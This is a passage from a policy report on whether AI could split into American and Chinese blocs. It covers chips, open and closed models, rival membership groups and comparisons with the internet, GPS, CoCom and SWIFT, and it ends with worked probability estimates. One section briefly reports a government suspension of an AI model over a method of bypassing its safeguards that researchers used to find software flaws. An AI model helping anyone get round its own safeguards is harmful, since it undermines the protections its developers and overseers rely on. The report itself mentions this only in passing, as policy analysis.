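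Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model in May 2026, cost $1.71 per million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $11.25. The lower price also attracts customers in countries friendly to the United States.

Chinese models are now good enough to be considered as alternatives to American ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. A country that lost access to American models would therefore fall back about three months at current rates of progress, if it had the computing power to run the replacement. It would lose much more by leaving the internet's common root, so the threat of losing access to American models puts less pressure on a country to choose a bloc.

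The small gap between American and Chinese models may partly depend on Chinese developers having access to American models. American officials and AI companies accuse Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. China denies this. If the accusation is true, a real split that cut off this access would widen the gap and make Chinese models less attractive to everyone else. García-Herrero doubts that governments could enforce such a cut-off, because distillation leaves almost no trace.

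In the United States and China, the other side's best closed models are either unavailable or under growing political scrutiny. Lang and colleagues also expect each side to tune its open models for its own hardware, so using the other side's models would take more engineering work even where nobody forbids it. For now, open weights work on both sides, which keeps the model layer from separating.

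### The June 2026 restriction

The sharpest interruption of access so far affected America's allies as well as its rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic held back the public release of Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that the US government and selected companies could prepare for it. In June it publicly released Claude Fable, a version with built-in safeguards. Days later the government used an export control directive to order Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States.

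Anthropic could not separate its customers that way, so it had to suspend the model for everyone, Americans included. In her column, García-Herrero describes the interruption as brief and uses it to argue that even a cut-off like this doesn't stop capability from crossing the border, because it still spreads through open weights and distillation.

The directive separated Americans from all foreigners, rather than one bloc from another. It treated researchers in London and Beijing as equally foreign, and it gave no exemption to British or Japanese citizens, although both countries had signed the Pax Silica Declaration six months earlier. If the American government kept doing this, the likely result would be several groups of countries that each wanted their own supplier, which is closer to Gartner's forecast than to a division in two.

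The episode also weakens the American government's case for other countries to buy a full American package of chips, cloud, models and software. Buyers now know that one of those parts can become unavailable within days of its launch, while an open-weight model on their own servers would have kept running.

### Applications and research

Much of the separation in China's platforms carries over to AI applications. American assistants are unavailable there, domestic firms offer full replacements, and the Apple arrangement shows that even a global product needs a Chinese version. By the standard already applied to search and social networking, AI applications are separate in China. But ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so no split in AI assistants can reach the ten-year mark before late 2032.

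Outside China people mix products freely, and India mixes partners as a matter of policy. It works with the United States on infrastructure, the EU on governance and the Emirates on computing power, and to a lesser degree with China through groups such as BRICS. Although India has banned hundreds of Chinese apps and signed the San Francisco Declaration, it would be a poor fit for an American bloc. Lang and colleagues describe it as large enough to refuse to choose a side, "at least for now".

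Europe and Canada have the same ambition on a smaller scale. Mistral, the French developer that the EU treats as its champion, had about 2% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, and its models were 3 to 10 months behind the frontier. Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany have announced a combination worth $20 billion. Lang and colleagues think Europe could become a pole for countries that want neither power's technology, but none of these firms is close to large enough for that yet.

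The table omits research because it is difficult to restrict. China now accounts for about a third of the most-cited 10% of AI publications, ahead of the United States, and Chinese laboratories build directly on each other's published weights. Altman and Bastian found that scientific collaboration between the two countries has fallen, but their data cover all of science, not just AI. Researchers in both countries can still read the same papers, but fewer of them work together.

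### Rules

No country has yet had to break one bloc's AI rules to follow the other's. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the American statement on AI as a commitment to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. WAICO's founding agreement calls for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. A government could sign both without contradicting itself, and neither sets tests that companies must pass.

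The binding rules are national, such as American export controls and China's requirement that state-funded data centres use domestic chips. These two restrict what passes between the United States and China. Elsewhere, governments set their own conditions on data, privacy and public purchasing, and a product that meets one country's conditions may need changes for the next. Rules therefore rate as "restricted" almost everywhere, often for reasons unrelated to either power.

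A government can hold two positions at once, as the EU did in June 2026. Its technology package that month, which includes a Cloud and AI Development Act, was meant to let it avoid depending on either side, but it also signed the Pax Silica Declaration. García-Herrero thinks the two are compatible only until someone forces the EU to choose, and the State Department's letter was an attempt to do that.

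So far the clash is over membership rather than law. Kazakhstan can buy Nvidia chips and run a Chinese model on them without breaking any Pax Silica or WAICO rule, but it could lose its place in Pax Silica if the State Department decides that it has engaged "substantively" with WAICO.

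## Does the internet's record apply to AI?

One argument against AI blocs starts from the internet. People predicted for 25 years that the internet would break apart, its networks stayed connected, and so forecasts that AI will break apart deserve the same doubt. Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. The internet's routing, names and technical standards have not split since 2001.
2. They held together because every network gained from reaching the others, no single state could withhold the protocols, and a second system would have cost a lot and brought little.
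3. AI is like the internet in all these ways.
4. AI will therefore probably not split permanently.

In her Caixin Global column, García-Herrero accepts this account of the internet and extends it to telephone systems, but doubts that it applies to AI.

### What held the internet together

Lambach (2019) argued in *The internet is already fragmented* that the internet was much more fragmented than people thought but was still holding together. Both claims still seem right, since the world shares one routing system while China has its own platforms. The record of routing and names therefore applies only to AI layers that behave like them. AI applications behave more like platforms, where China did split off.

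Network effects are the best-supported part of the explanation, as the fates of New.net and China's home-grown 3G standard showed.

No state could withhold the Internet Protocol, because anyone can read its specification and build equipment for it. The United States did have power over domain names, because ICANN managed the root of the domain name system under a contract with the US Commerce Department until 2016. A commentary in Tech Policy Press lists internet governance institutions, cloud services and semiconductors among the chokepoints that give the United States its power over technology. Yet the United States never removed a rival country's domain ending from the root, and it opposed the creditors who wanted North Korea's.

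The United States may have held back because removal would have backfired. Chinese internet providers could have kept using a copy of the old root, and the United States would have split a network that earned American companies a great deal of money. Goodwill may have helped too. Brookings' *The consequences of a fragmenting, less global internet* calls the internet an "artifact of a time in which global cooperation seemed reasonable". If goodwill was part of the reason, the internet's record is a weaker guide to AI in a period of export controls.

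### A model works without its rivals

The strongest reason the internet stayed in one piece is that a network is of little use if it reaches nobody else. This doesn't apply to AI models or chips. A hospital can run an open-weight model on a computer with no outside connection, and the model will summarise patients' notes just as well even if the country bans every other model. Chips also do the same work whatever chips other countries use.

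AI has some network effects, but they mostly tie customers to suppliers. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, although open ones are often cheaper. It attributes this to developers building their products around one company's interface and then finding it expensive to switch. When OpenAI changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations.

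This kind of lock-in doesn't connect American suppliers to Chinese ones. It would make a split harder to reverse but no less likely, much as WeChat's huge user base keeps people in China on WeChat. This could change if AI agents from different companies had to interact regularly, because they would need common protocols and being cut off from one another would make them less useful.

AI research is dividing even though it is the AI activity in which the United States and China gain most clearly from contact. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds a sphere of influence forming around each country. Britain and Germany, for example, are integrated with American AI research but not with Chinese research. China has significant partners in fewer countries than the United States does, though its influence is growing. Under the China Initiative of 2018 to 2022, American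 authorities investigated Chinese researchers working in the United States, which is part of the background to this division.

### Who can withhold what

Chips are the easiest part of AI to withhold, because they are physical goods and very few firms make the best ones. Weymouth (2025) reports in *Digital Disintegration* that Nvidia supplies 92% of the graphics processors in data centres and TSMC accounts for 65% of the world's contract chipmaking.

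Closed models run on servers their owners control, so the owners can switch off access. Governments have also started to treat these models like chips by restricting their export. Chander (2026) notes in *The National Security Internet* that AI systems now need export licences.

Open-weight models are the part of AI most like the internet's protocols, since nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. But models become outdated much faster than protocols. The older version of the Internet Protocol dates from 1981 and still carries traffic worldwide, while a model from 2024 is a poor substitute for a current one. The developers of DeepSeek or Kimi could stop publishing new weights, or the Chinese government could order them to stop. A country that relied on these models would keep its copies but fall further behind every month.

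So far Chinese developers have become more open under pressure. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that tighter American restrictions are associated with a more open and widely distributed ecosystem in China. The restrictions may not have caused this, since both governments already favoured open-source AI before the chip controls escalated, and giving models away is also a good way to win users abroad. But sharing weights lets many firms improve the same model, which helps when computing power is scarce. If that is part of the reason for the openness, American limits on chips have helped to keep the model layer common.

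### The price of a second system

A second DNS root needs only some servers and a list of top-level domains, but its users lose contact with everyone who relies on the first. Customers of a second chip industry lose much less, since they give up some performance and have to rewrite software, though the industry takes years and enormous sums to build.

Governments will spend more on a technology that is useful on its own. Hawkins thinks a complete national internet is possible only with authoritarian rule, massive state investment and decades of deliberate isolation, and he considers it a dead end for democracies. China already meets those conditions, and it is now funding its own AI chips. Democracies are also spending heavily on AI, for example through the EU's InvestAI. But much of that money pays for data centres full of American-designed chips, so it reduces dependence on American cloud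 companies more than on Nvidia.

García-Herrero points out that the cost of separating could also fall suddenly. If China learned to make advanced lithography machines, the West would lose its main means of control. She thinks the division in hardware would then deepen, because China would have even less reason to buy from the West.

Weymouth gives a reason to expect countries to form groups instead of becoming fully independent. Computing power, talent, energy and capital are spread around the world, so even powerful states need partners. He calls the resulting coalitions of governments and AI firms "techno-blocs". They coordinate control of key inputs and exclude outsiders, but a state can belong to several, perhaps one for computing power and another for energy. His concept is looser than this report's definition of an AI bloc, and it fits Kazakhstan's position better than the State Department's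 rule against belonging to both camps does.

The table compares each layer with the internet's protocols.

| Layer | Does it gain from reaching rivals? | Can one government withhold it? | Is a second system worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet protocols | Yes, greatly | No | No, because users lose contact |
| Chips | Hardly | Largely, with help from allies | For China, yes |
| Cloud | A little | Yes, by ordering providers to refuse customers | Often, if chips are available |
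| Closed models | Hardly | Yes, within hours | Only for a few rich states |
| Open-weight models | Hardly | Not once released, though it can stop new ones | Cheap, since anyone can start from existing weights |
| Applications | Some, through their users | Yes | Yes, where the home market is large |
| Rules | Some, because firms prefer one set | No | Cheap to write, costly for exporters |

No layer of AI has all three properties that protected the internet's protocols. The analogy therefore fails as a general argument, though parts of it still apply to open-weight models.

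### Making other countries' networks worse

Mueller's case against a split assumes that a country leaves the internet by choice and suffers the harm itself. The legal scholar Mailyn Fidler (2025), in *A New Chapter in Internet Fragmentation*, argues that states also use fragmentation to project power outwards. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard quotes her as saying that states use it both to tend their own walled gardens and "to make others' gardens worse".

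Fidler's examples include export controls on chips, which could weaken AI-powered internet services in China; sanctions that block Iranians' access to cloud services; and sabotage, such as the cutting of cables in the Red Sea, apparently by Houthi rebels. States also compete over the rules, for instance by promoting rival agreements on cybercrime. According to UNH Law's *Internet Fragmentation's Outward Turn*, a notice about her longer article, the aim is to "deny or degrade" the internet in other states.

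Kohler found a similar gap in Mueller's argument, since the largest network may gain by shutting a rival out.

Fidler's definition is very broad, though. She counts the lack of investment in cables to Africa as fragmentation by absence, although nobody there lost a connection. Damage to cables also doesn't create a separate internet. An attacker can slow a country's connection by cutting a cable, but the country returns to the same internet when a ship repairs it. *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?* attributes the resilience of undersea cables over decades to spare routes, operators carrying each other's traffic and companies sharing the cost of repairs.

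Her argument applies more directly to AI, because a supplier can deny service to a whole country without touching any cables. The clearest case so far began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received the US directive on its two newest models. The Commerce Department sent it, an official told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

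Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a method of bypassing the model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had used the method to find software flaws, and that much weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

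The directive cut off customers abroad from the models, which is the kind of denial Fidler describes, but the government probably didn't intend to damage their countries. It seems to have wanted to keep foreigners from getting a hacking tool. The controls on chips for China fit her argument better, since they are meant to hold back a rival.

Customers could still switch to Anthropic's other models, which the directive did not cover, or to rival models. The effect was therefore a little like that of Cogent's departure from Russia, when traffic took other paths. Chips are much harder to replace because almost everyone buys them from one company.

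The reaction abroad to Anthropic's model shutdown resembled the one after the Snowden leaks. Fortune (2026) reported that the shutdown confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch", and the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described it as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported a proposal in India for a fund of $5 billion a year for domestic AI. According to The Decoder, some European researchers wanted massive joint investment, while others thought that Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

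These plans deserve the same skepticism as Brazil's and Germany's in 2013, since a proposed fund may not produce a working model. But this time customers lost a service they were using, whereas the Snowden leaks revealed spying on services that kept working. Another interruption may come soon, since the American government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

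### Satellite navigation, Soviet computers and bank messages

The internet is only one possible comparison. Three other technologies share its international reach but differ in who could withhold them.

| Case | Dates | Outcome | Do the systems work together? | Closest AI layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | GPS complete in 1995, Galileo in service from 2016, BeiDou worldwide from 2020 | Several complete systems, which civilians share | Yes, one phone can use them all | Models |
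| Cold War computing | Western controls from 1950 to 1994 | Separate industries for about four decades | Partly, because Soviet machines copied IBM's design | Chips |
| Payment messaging | SWIFT since 1977, CIPS since 2015 | One main system, which shuts out some banks | Largely, and many banks use both | Cloud and closed models |

The American military built GPS and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. Russia had its own system, GLONASS, which was complete by 1995, decayed for lack of money and was complete again in 2011. The European Union and China didn't want to depend on a foreign military either, so they built Galileo and BeiDou. The EU approved Galileo's development in 2002 and started services 14 years later, while China needed 20 years from its first BeiDou satellite to worldwide coverage.

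The result was four satellite navigation systems that ordinary users treat as one. A receiver only picks up signals, and it works better with more satellites in view, so phone makers had good reason to support all four. Governments also cooperated. The United States objected that Galileo's planned signal would overlap with a military GPS signal, and in 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed on a compatible civilian design.

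AI models could develop as satellite navigation did. Several governments might fund their own models to avoid depending on the United States, while software makers let customers switch between models. Countries would then still share a common layer of models, even with more suppliers. The comparison is weaker for the best closed models, because their owners charge for access and can refuse customers, whereas anyone with a receiver can use GPS.

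Soviet computing is the most worrying precedent. From 1950 the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360, and built the copies with its eastern European allies. These machines could run software written for IBM's computers, much of which the Soviet side obtained without permission. But the hardware stayed behind the West's, partly because of the controls and partly because central planning gave factories little reason to improve it.

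CoCom lasted for more than 40 years, although its members often disagreed. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy resisted, and he lifted the sanctions within five months. Smugglers and dishonest exporters also evaded the rules. A division in hardware can evidently survive disagreements among allies and steady evasion, and software can still cross it. García-Herrero expects something similar for AI.

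But China is in a much stronger position than the Soviet Union was. It makes a large share of the world's electronics, and its models are close to the best. Controls therefore cost the West more to maintain, which makes a lasting split less likely. China can also build a complete alternative, which the Soviet Union never managed, and that makes a lasting split more likely.

SWIFT is a bank-owned cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under EU sanctions, reconnected many of them in 2016 after the nuclear deal, and suspended some again in 2018. In March 2022 it disconnected seven Russian banks. Russia had been building its own messaging system since 2014, and in 2015 China opened CIPS, which settles payments in renminbi.

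CIPS has grown a great deal in over ten years without replacing SWIFT. Many banks that use CIPS still send their instructions through SWIFT, and the two systems do somewhat different jobs, since SWIFT carries messages but doesn't move money. Network effects explain much of SWIFT's continued use, because a bank that left would lose its connection to thousands of others.

Closed models and cloud services resemble SWIFT in that a government can order a supplier to drop foreign customers at short notice. They are easier to leave than SWIFT, because a company can change its model without losing contact with anyone. So repeated cut-offs would probably drive customers away from American AI faster than sanctions have driven banks away from SWIFT.

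One of these three technologies split for decades. That one-in-three rate means little because the cases were chosen for their resemblance to parts of AI, and the rate would change with a different choice of cases.

### Unusual technology or over-predicted splits?

On one reading, the internet's record comes from a technology that is unusually hard to split. That reading is right about chips, which are easier to split. A government can withhold them, each side's chips work without the other's, and Soviet computing shows that such a division can last. The 25 quiet years in internet routing are therefore almost no evidence about whether chips will split.

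On the other reading, the record is mainly about forecasters, who expected too many splits. This lesson doesn't depend on how AI works, because people can still mistake a government's plan for a finished system, or a crisis for a permanent change. The reactions to the June shutdown created many chances to make these mistakes. The lesson is limited, though, because forecasters exaggerated the danger to routing but not the spread of restrictions on platforms.

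The second reading is more convincing about whether other countries will follow the United States and China into two blocs. Schmidt expected many to follow China's internet, and hardly any have. Most countries also kept using whatever satellite navigation and payment systems they could get. Merrill, in *Fragmentation & centralization*, similarly found the internet "multi-polar" and thought it too simple to contrast a free, global side with a closed one.

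Soviet computing is the exception, but it depended partly on the Soviet Union having troops in several of the countries that helped build its computers, and on their governments not being able to easily buy Western ones instead. China has no such hold over Kazakhstan or Brazil. In its letter, the State Department threatens countries with losing their place as trusted partners, and that threat could become serious if access to American chips came to depend on being one.

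## How likely is a permanent split in AI?

A permanent split in AI chips between the United States and China has roughly a one-in-six chance of beginning by the end of 2035. The chance that most countries end up confined to one side's models, and stay that way for ten years, is about 3%. These are this report's own estimates and depend on a few judgements. Readers who disagree with one can substitute their own and recalculate.

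The two numbers are far apart because, as García-Herrero argues, governments can restrict access to hardware more easily than to software. A single probability that "AI splits" would combine largely unrelated events.

### Three questions that someone could settle

| Question | It comes true if | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chip supply | During 2035, American-designed chips provide less than 5% of the AI computing power added in China, and Chinese-designed chips less than 5% of that added in the United States | Chip companies' annual reports, set against Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity |
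| Separate models | On 31 December 2035, companies in at least 97 of the UN's 193 member states can lawfully use the current leading models, open or closed, of only one side | National laws and the developers' lists of countries they serve |
| Separate membership | On 31 December 2035, Pax Silica and WAICO (or direct successors) each have at least 25 member countries, and no more than two countries belong to both | The two organisations' own membership lists |

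If a source has stopped publishing by then, three outside specialists decide by majority. A fallback like this is important. Lawrence (2023) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether controlled chips would reach China by 2024, 2026 or 2032 (*Will chips covered by the 2022 US export controls be exported*). Metaculus annulled all three dates in March 2025, so nobody's forecast counted. The question was complicated because chips can arrive by smuggling or under a licence, and the list of controlled chips changes.

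The chip question concerns only the two powers, so the answer could be yes even if no AI blocs form. A yes to either of the other two would require many countries to act.

The membership question needed the most careful wording because the obvious version would already be true. On 12 September 2026, Kazakhstan was the only country in both organisations, according to 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026). If the organisations had drawn their 25 and 38 members at random from the UN's 193, about five countries would belong to both (25 × 38 / 193 = 4.9). The actual overlap is smaller, but the organisations are new and recruited friendly countries first. The question therefore asks whether the overlap will still be small after nine years of recruiting.

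"Member" here excludes observers and countries that signed only the American AI Opportunity Statement. WAICO's council can grant observer status, as SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) explains, and Pax Silica also has observers. The number of members also depends on the date. When Kazakhstan joined in June 2026, the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* described an alliance of 15 countries. By August, the declaration had 25 signatories.

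### The chip estimate in full

The estimate for a permanent split by 2035 starts at 20%, roughly halfway between the rates from two poor comparisons. Of the five internet layers scored earlier (routing, names, standards, platforms and data), only platforms became separate between the United States and China in 25 years. One in five over 25 years is equivalent to about 8% over the nine years to 2035. Of the three technologies compared with AI, only Cold War computing split, which gives 33%. Neither rate is reliable alone, because the internet is a poor comparison for chips and the three technologies were too few and were hand-picked.

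Each piece of evidence then adjusts this figure by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the split is coming divided by the chance of seeing it if the split isn't coming. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The ratio multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), rather than the probability p, so an estimate of 20% is first converted to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

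| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if a split is coming | Chance if not | Ratio | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Both governments limit the chip trade | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| The United States loosened its controls in December 2025 | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.45 | 31% |
| China still needs foreign machines to make advanced chips | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.225 | 18% |
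| Huawei's chips already run leading Chinese models | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.3375 | 25% |

President Trump loosened chip export controls by announcing that the government would license sales of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defends the decision. The loosening gets a ratio only a little below 1 because China has been limiting its own purchases.

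The percentages in the second and third columns are guesses. The first and last pieces of evidence also overlap, since Chinese firms use Huawei's chips partly because their government tells them to. Without the last row, the estimate would be 18%.

So the chance that chip supply is separate in 2035 is about 25%. That is not yet the chance of a permanent split, because the separation also has to last ten years, a step that forecasters of internet splits usually left out. Six separations from the earlier sections are old enough to judge. Cold War computing, China's platforms, the rival network protocols of the 1970s to 1990s, and the break between Cogent and Hurricane Electric all lasted at least ten years. Jon Postel's alternative root and China's 3G standard did not. Four out of six is 67%, and

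25% × 67% = **17%**.

The 67% may be too high, because people remember long splits better than short ones. But a country that has paid for its own chip industry has good reason to keep buying from it.

### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Value used | Lower and higher values | Resulting chance of a permanent split |
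|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 20% | 8% and 33% | 7% and 27% |
| Ratio for China's need for foreign machines | 0.5 | 0.25 and 1 | 10% and 27% |
| Ratio for limits by both governments | 3 | 1.5 and 5 | 10% and 24% |
| Chance that a split lasts ten years | 67% | 40% and 90% | 10% and 23% |

Of the four assumptions, the starting rate affects the estimate most. Varying it alone moves the estimate from 7% to 27%, which is the range given here. The estimate can fall outside that range, since it is 1% with all four assumptions at their lower values and 62% with all four at their higher values. Nobody can know this probability to within a few points.

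None of the comparisons includes a technology that improves as fast as AI. If either government came to see AI as a decisive military advantage, it would have a much stronger reason to keep chips from the other, and estimates of a permanent split based on the internet's history would be too low.

### Models

No layer of the internet has split most countries into two camps in the past 25 years. Moving 97 countries is hard, so this estimate assumes a 1 in 200 chance of such a split in the first year. After 25 years without one, that gives a 4% chance over the next nine years.

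Three pieces of evidence then cancel out:

- The United States has started telling countries that they can't be in both camps. This gets a ratio of 2.
- Open-weight models spread easily, which gets a ratio of one third. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.
- China is considering limits on overseas access to its models, as ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) reports. This gets a ratio of 1.5.

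The three factors multiply to 1 (2 × 1/3 × 1.5), so the estimate stays at 4%. The ten-year step then lowers it to about 3%. A first-year chance of 1 in 50 would give 7%, and ignoring the American pressure would give about 1%.

The conditions for a permanent split are hard to meet because American and Chinese companies both publish open-weight models. Companies that lost access to ChatGPT could still run Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, unless a law or a licence stopped them. Confining a country to Chinese models would therefore mean blocking the American open models too, and confining it to American models would probably take a national ban on Chinese models that its programmers had already downloaded.

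### Membership

Precedents for rival organisations are mixed. No country belonged to both NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but many US allies joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that China launched, even though the United States discouraged them. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* lists Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom among the parties. One precedent each way gives a starting estimate of 50%.

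The American demand to choose gets a ratio of 2, but the handling of that demand gets 0.4 because there was little sign of enforcement. In August 2026 the State Department's letter was still an unsent draft that named neither China nor WAICO, according to The Next Web. Kazakhstan still belonged to both WAICO and Pax Silica in late October. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, was openly weighing an invitation to WAICO, and its digital ministry told parliament that ASEAN had no position on either organisation. Odds of 1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 correspond to a probability of 44%.

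ASEAN shows how the split could hold without any letter. Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica, while Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed up to WAICO at its founding, according to 商傳媒. No ASEAN member had joined both groups by September. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy thinks WAICO could give Singapore technology it can't develop itself and make it less dependent on the United States. If Singapore joins WAICO and the United States does nothing, others will probably follow.

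Both organisations also have to exist in 2035 with at least 25 member countries. WAICO has an estimated 80% chance of meeting this condition, because formal international bodies tend to survive. The Chinese-led bank was still gaining members after ten years, including Senegal, Tanzania and Armenia in 2025. Pax Silica has only an estimated 50% chance, because its declaration isn't binding and at least two more presidential elections will take place before the deadline. The chance that both meet the condition is therefore 80% × 50% = 40%, and 44% × 40% = 18%.

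The ten-year requirement lowers the estimate only slightly, because a separation that had held since WAICO's founding in July 2026 would be just seven months short of ten years at the deadline. Its chance of lasting the full ten years is estimated at 90%, which makes the final estimate 16%. That figure depends heavily on whether Pax Silica survives. It would be 8% if the chance that both WAICO and Pax Silica last were 20%, and 28% if that chance were 70%.

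| Question | True in 2035 | True and lasting ten years | Range for the lasting split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chip supply | 25% | 17% | 7% to 27% |
| Separate models | 4% | 3% | 1% to 7% |
| Separate membership | 18% | 16% | 8% to 28% |

The chance that all three come true can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so the forecast of two complete AI blocs, each with its own chips, models and members, gets 3% at most.

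### Published probabilities

Published forecasts on US–China technology mostly concern single policy steps with deadlines a year or two away, and none of those below covers a lasting split.

| Question | Where | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| New or expanded US export controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 5% (did not happen) |
| US export controls on some generative AI software before 2026 | Metaculus | 65%, then 18% |
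| Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure buys Chinese-designed AI chips before 2028 | Metaculus | 5% each |
| The French cloud company OVH does so before 2028 | Metaculus | 27% |
| Nvidia may sell its Blackwell chips directly to China before May 2026 | Manifold | 47%, then 11% |
| The United States bans Chinese AI models in 2025 | Manifold | 3% |
| A Chinese firm makes a large order of domestic AI chips before 2027 | Manifold | 95%, then 96% |

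The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* is a good model of how to write such a question. Its rules listed sources to check, such as the Federal Register, and specified in advance that global controls with exceptions for some countries would count. The crowd's 5% forecast has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025, but it was the last one before the question closed, when little time remained for anything to happen.

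Crowds can change their minds sharply about the next few months, so a ten-year estimate deserves a wide range. *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) set a deadline of the end of 2025. The forecast fell from 65% in about September of that year to 18% in about late October. The American government did restrict foreign access to a generative model in June 2026, less than six months after the deadline, so the forecasters who had said "yes" were roughly right about the direction of policy but wrong about the date. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the page for *US bans TSMC from selling advanced AI chips to all Chinese companies* listed the question on Blackwell chips at 47%. Manifold later had it at 11%.

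Metaculus users thought it very unlikely that the big American cloud providers would buy Chinese chips, so the chip question's condition for the American side is already close to being met. The answer will depend on how much China buys from Nvidia and its American rivals.

The 3% chance of an American ban on Chinese models and this report's similar figure for separate models measure different things. If the chance of a ban were 3% every year, the chance over nine years would be 24% (1 − 0.97⁹). That would still be a ban in one country, while a split into separate models, as this report defines it, would have to involve 97 countries.

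### Six indicators to watch

| Indicator | Now | What should change a forecaster's mind |
|---|---|---|
| American chip sales to China | Licences for the H200 since Trump's December 2025 announcement, with Chinese limits on buying | Either government ends all sales of AI chips for two years running |
| Chinese machines for printing the finest circuits | 5 to 10 years away, by one estimate | A Chinese factory sells chips made on them before 2031 |
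| Open weights from China | Leading developers publish most of their models, but Beijing is considering limits | The main developers publish no new flagship weights for a year |
| Gap between the best open-weight and closed models | About three months | More than a year |
| Countries in both organisations | One, in September 2026 | Five or more by the end of 2028, or Kazakhstan leaves one under pressure |
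| American penalties for joining WAICO | A draft letter, unsent in August 2026 | The United States refuses chip licences to a country because it joined |

The second indicator would change the chip estimate most. China's need for foreign machines currently halves the odds. If Chinese factories were selling chips made on Chinese machines by 2031, that ratio of 0.5 might become 2. The odds would then be 0.25 × 3 × 0.6 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.35, a probability of 57%, and the chance of a permanent split would rise from 17% to 38%.

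If the gap between open and closed models widened, countries could no longer switch to open models without falling far behind, so an American threat to cut off a country that joined WAICO would be much stronger.

Refusing a chip licence would be the clearest sign of blocs, because it would tie what countries can buy to the membership lists. Forecasters should wait for an actual refusal, since the State Department's draft letter made headlines in August but didn't change what anyone could buy.
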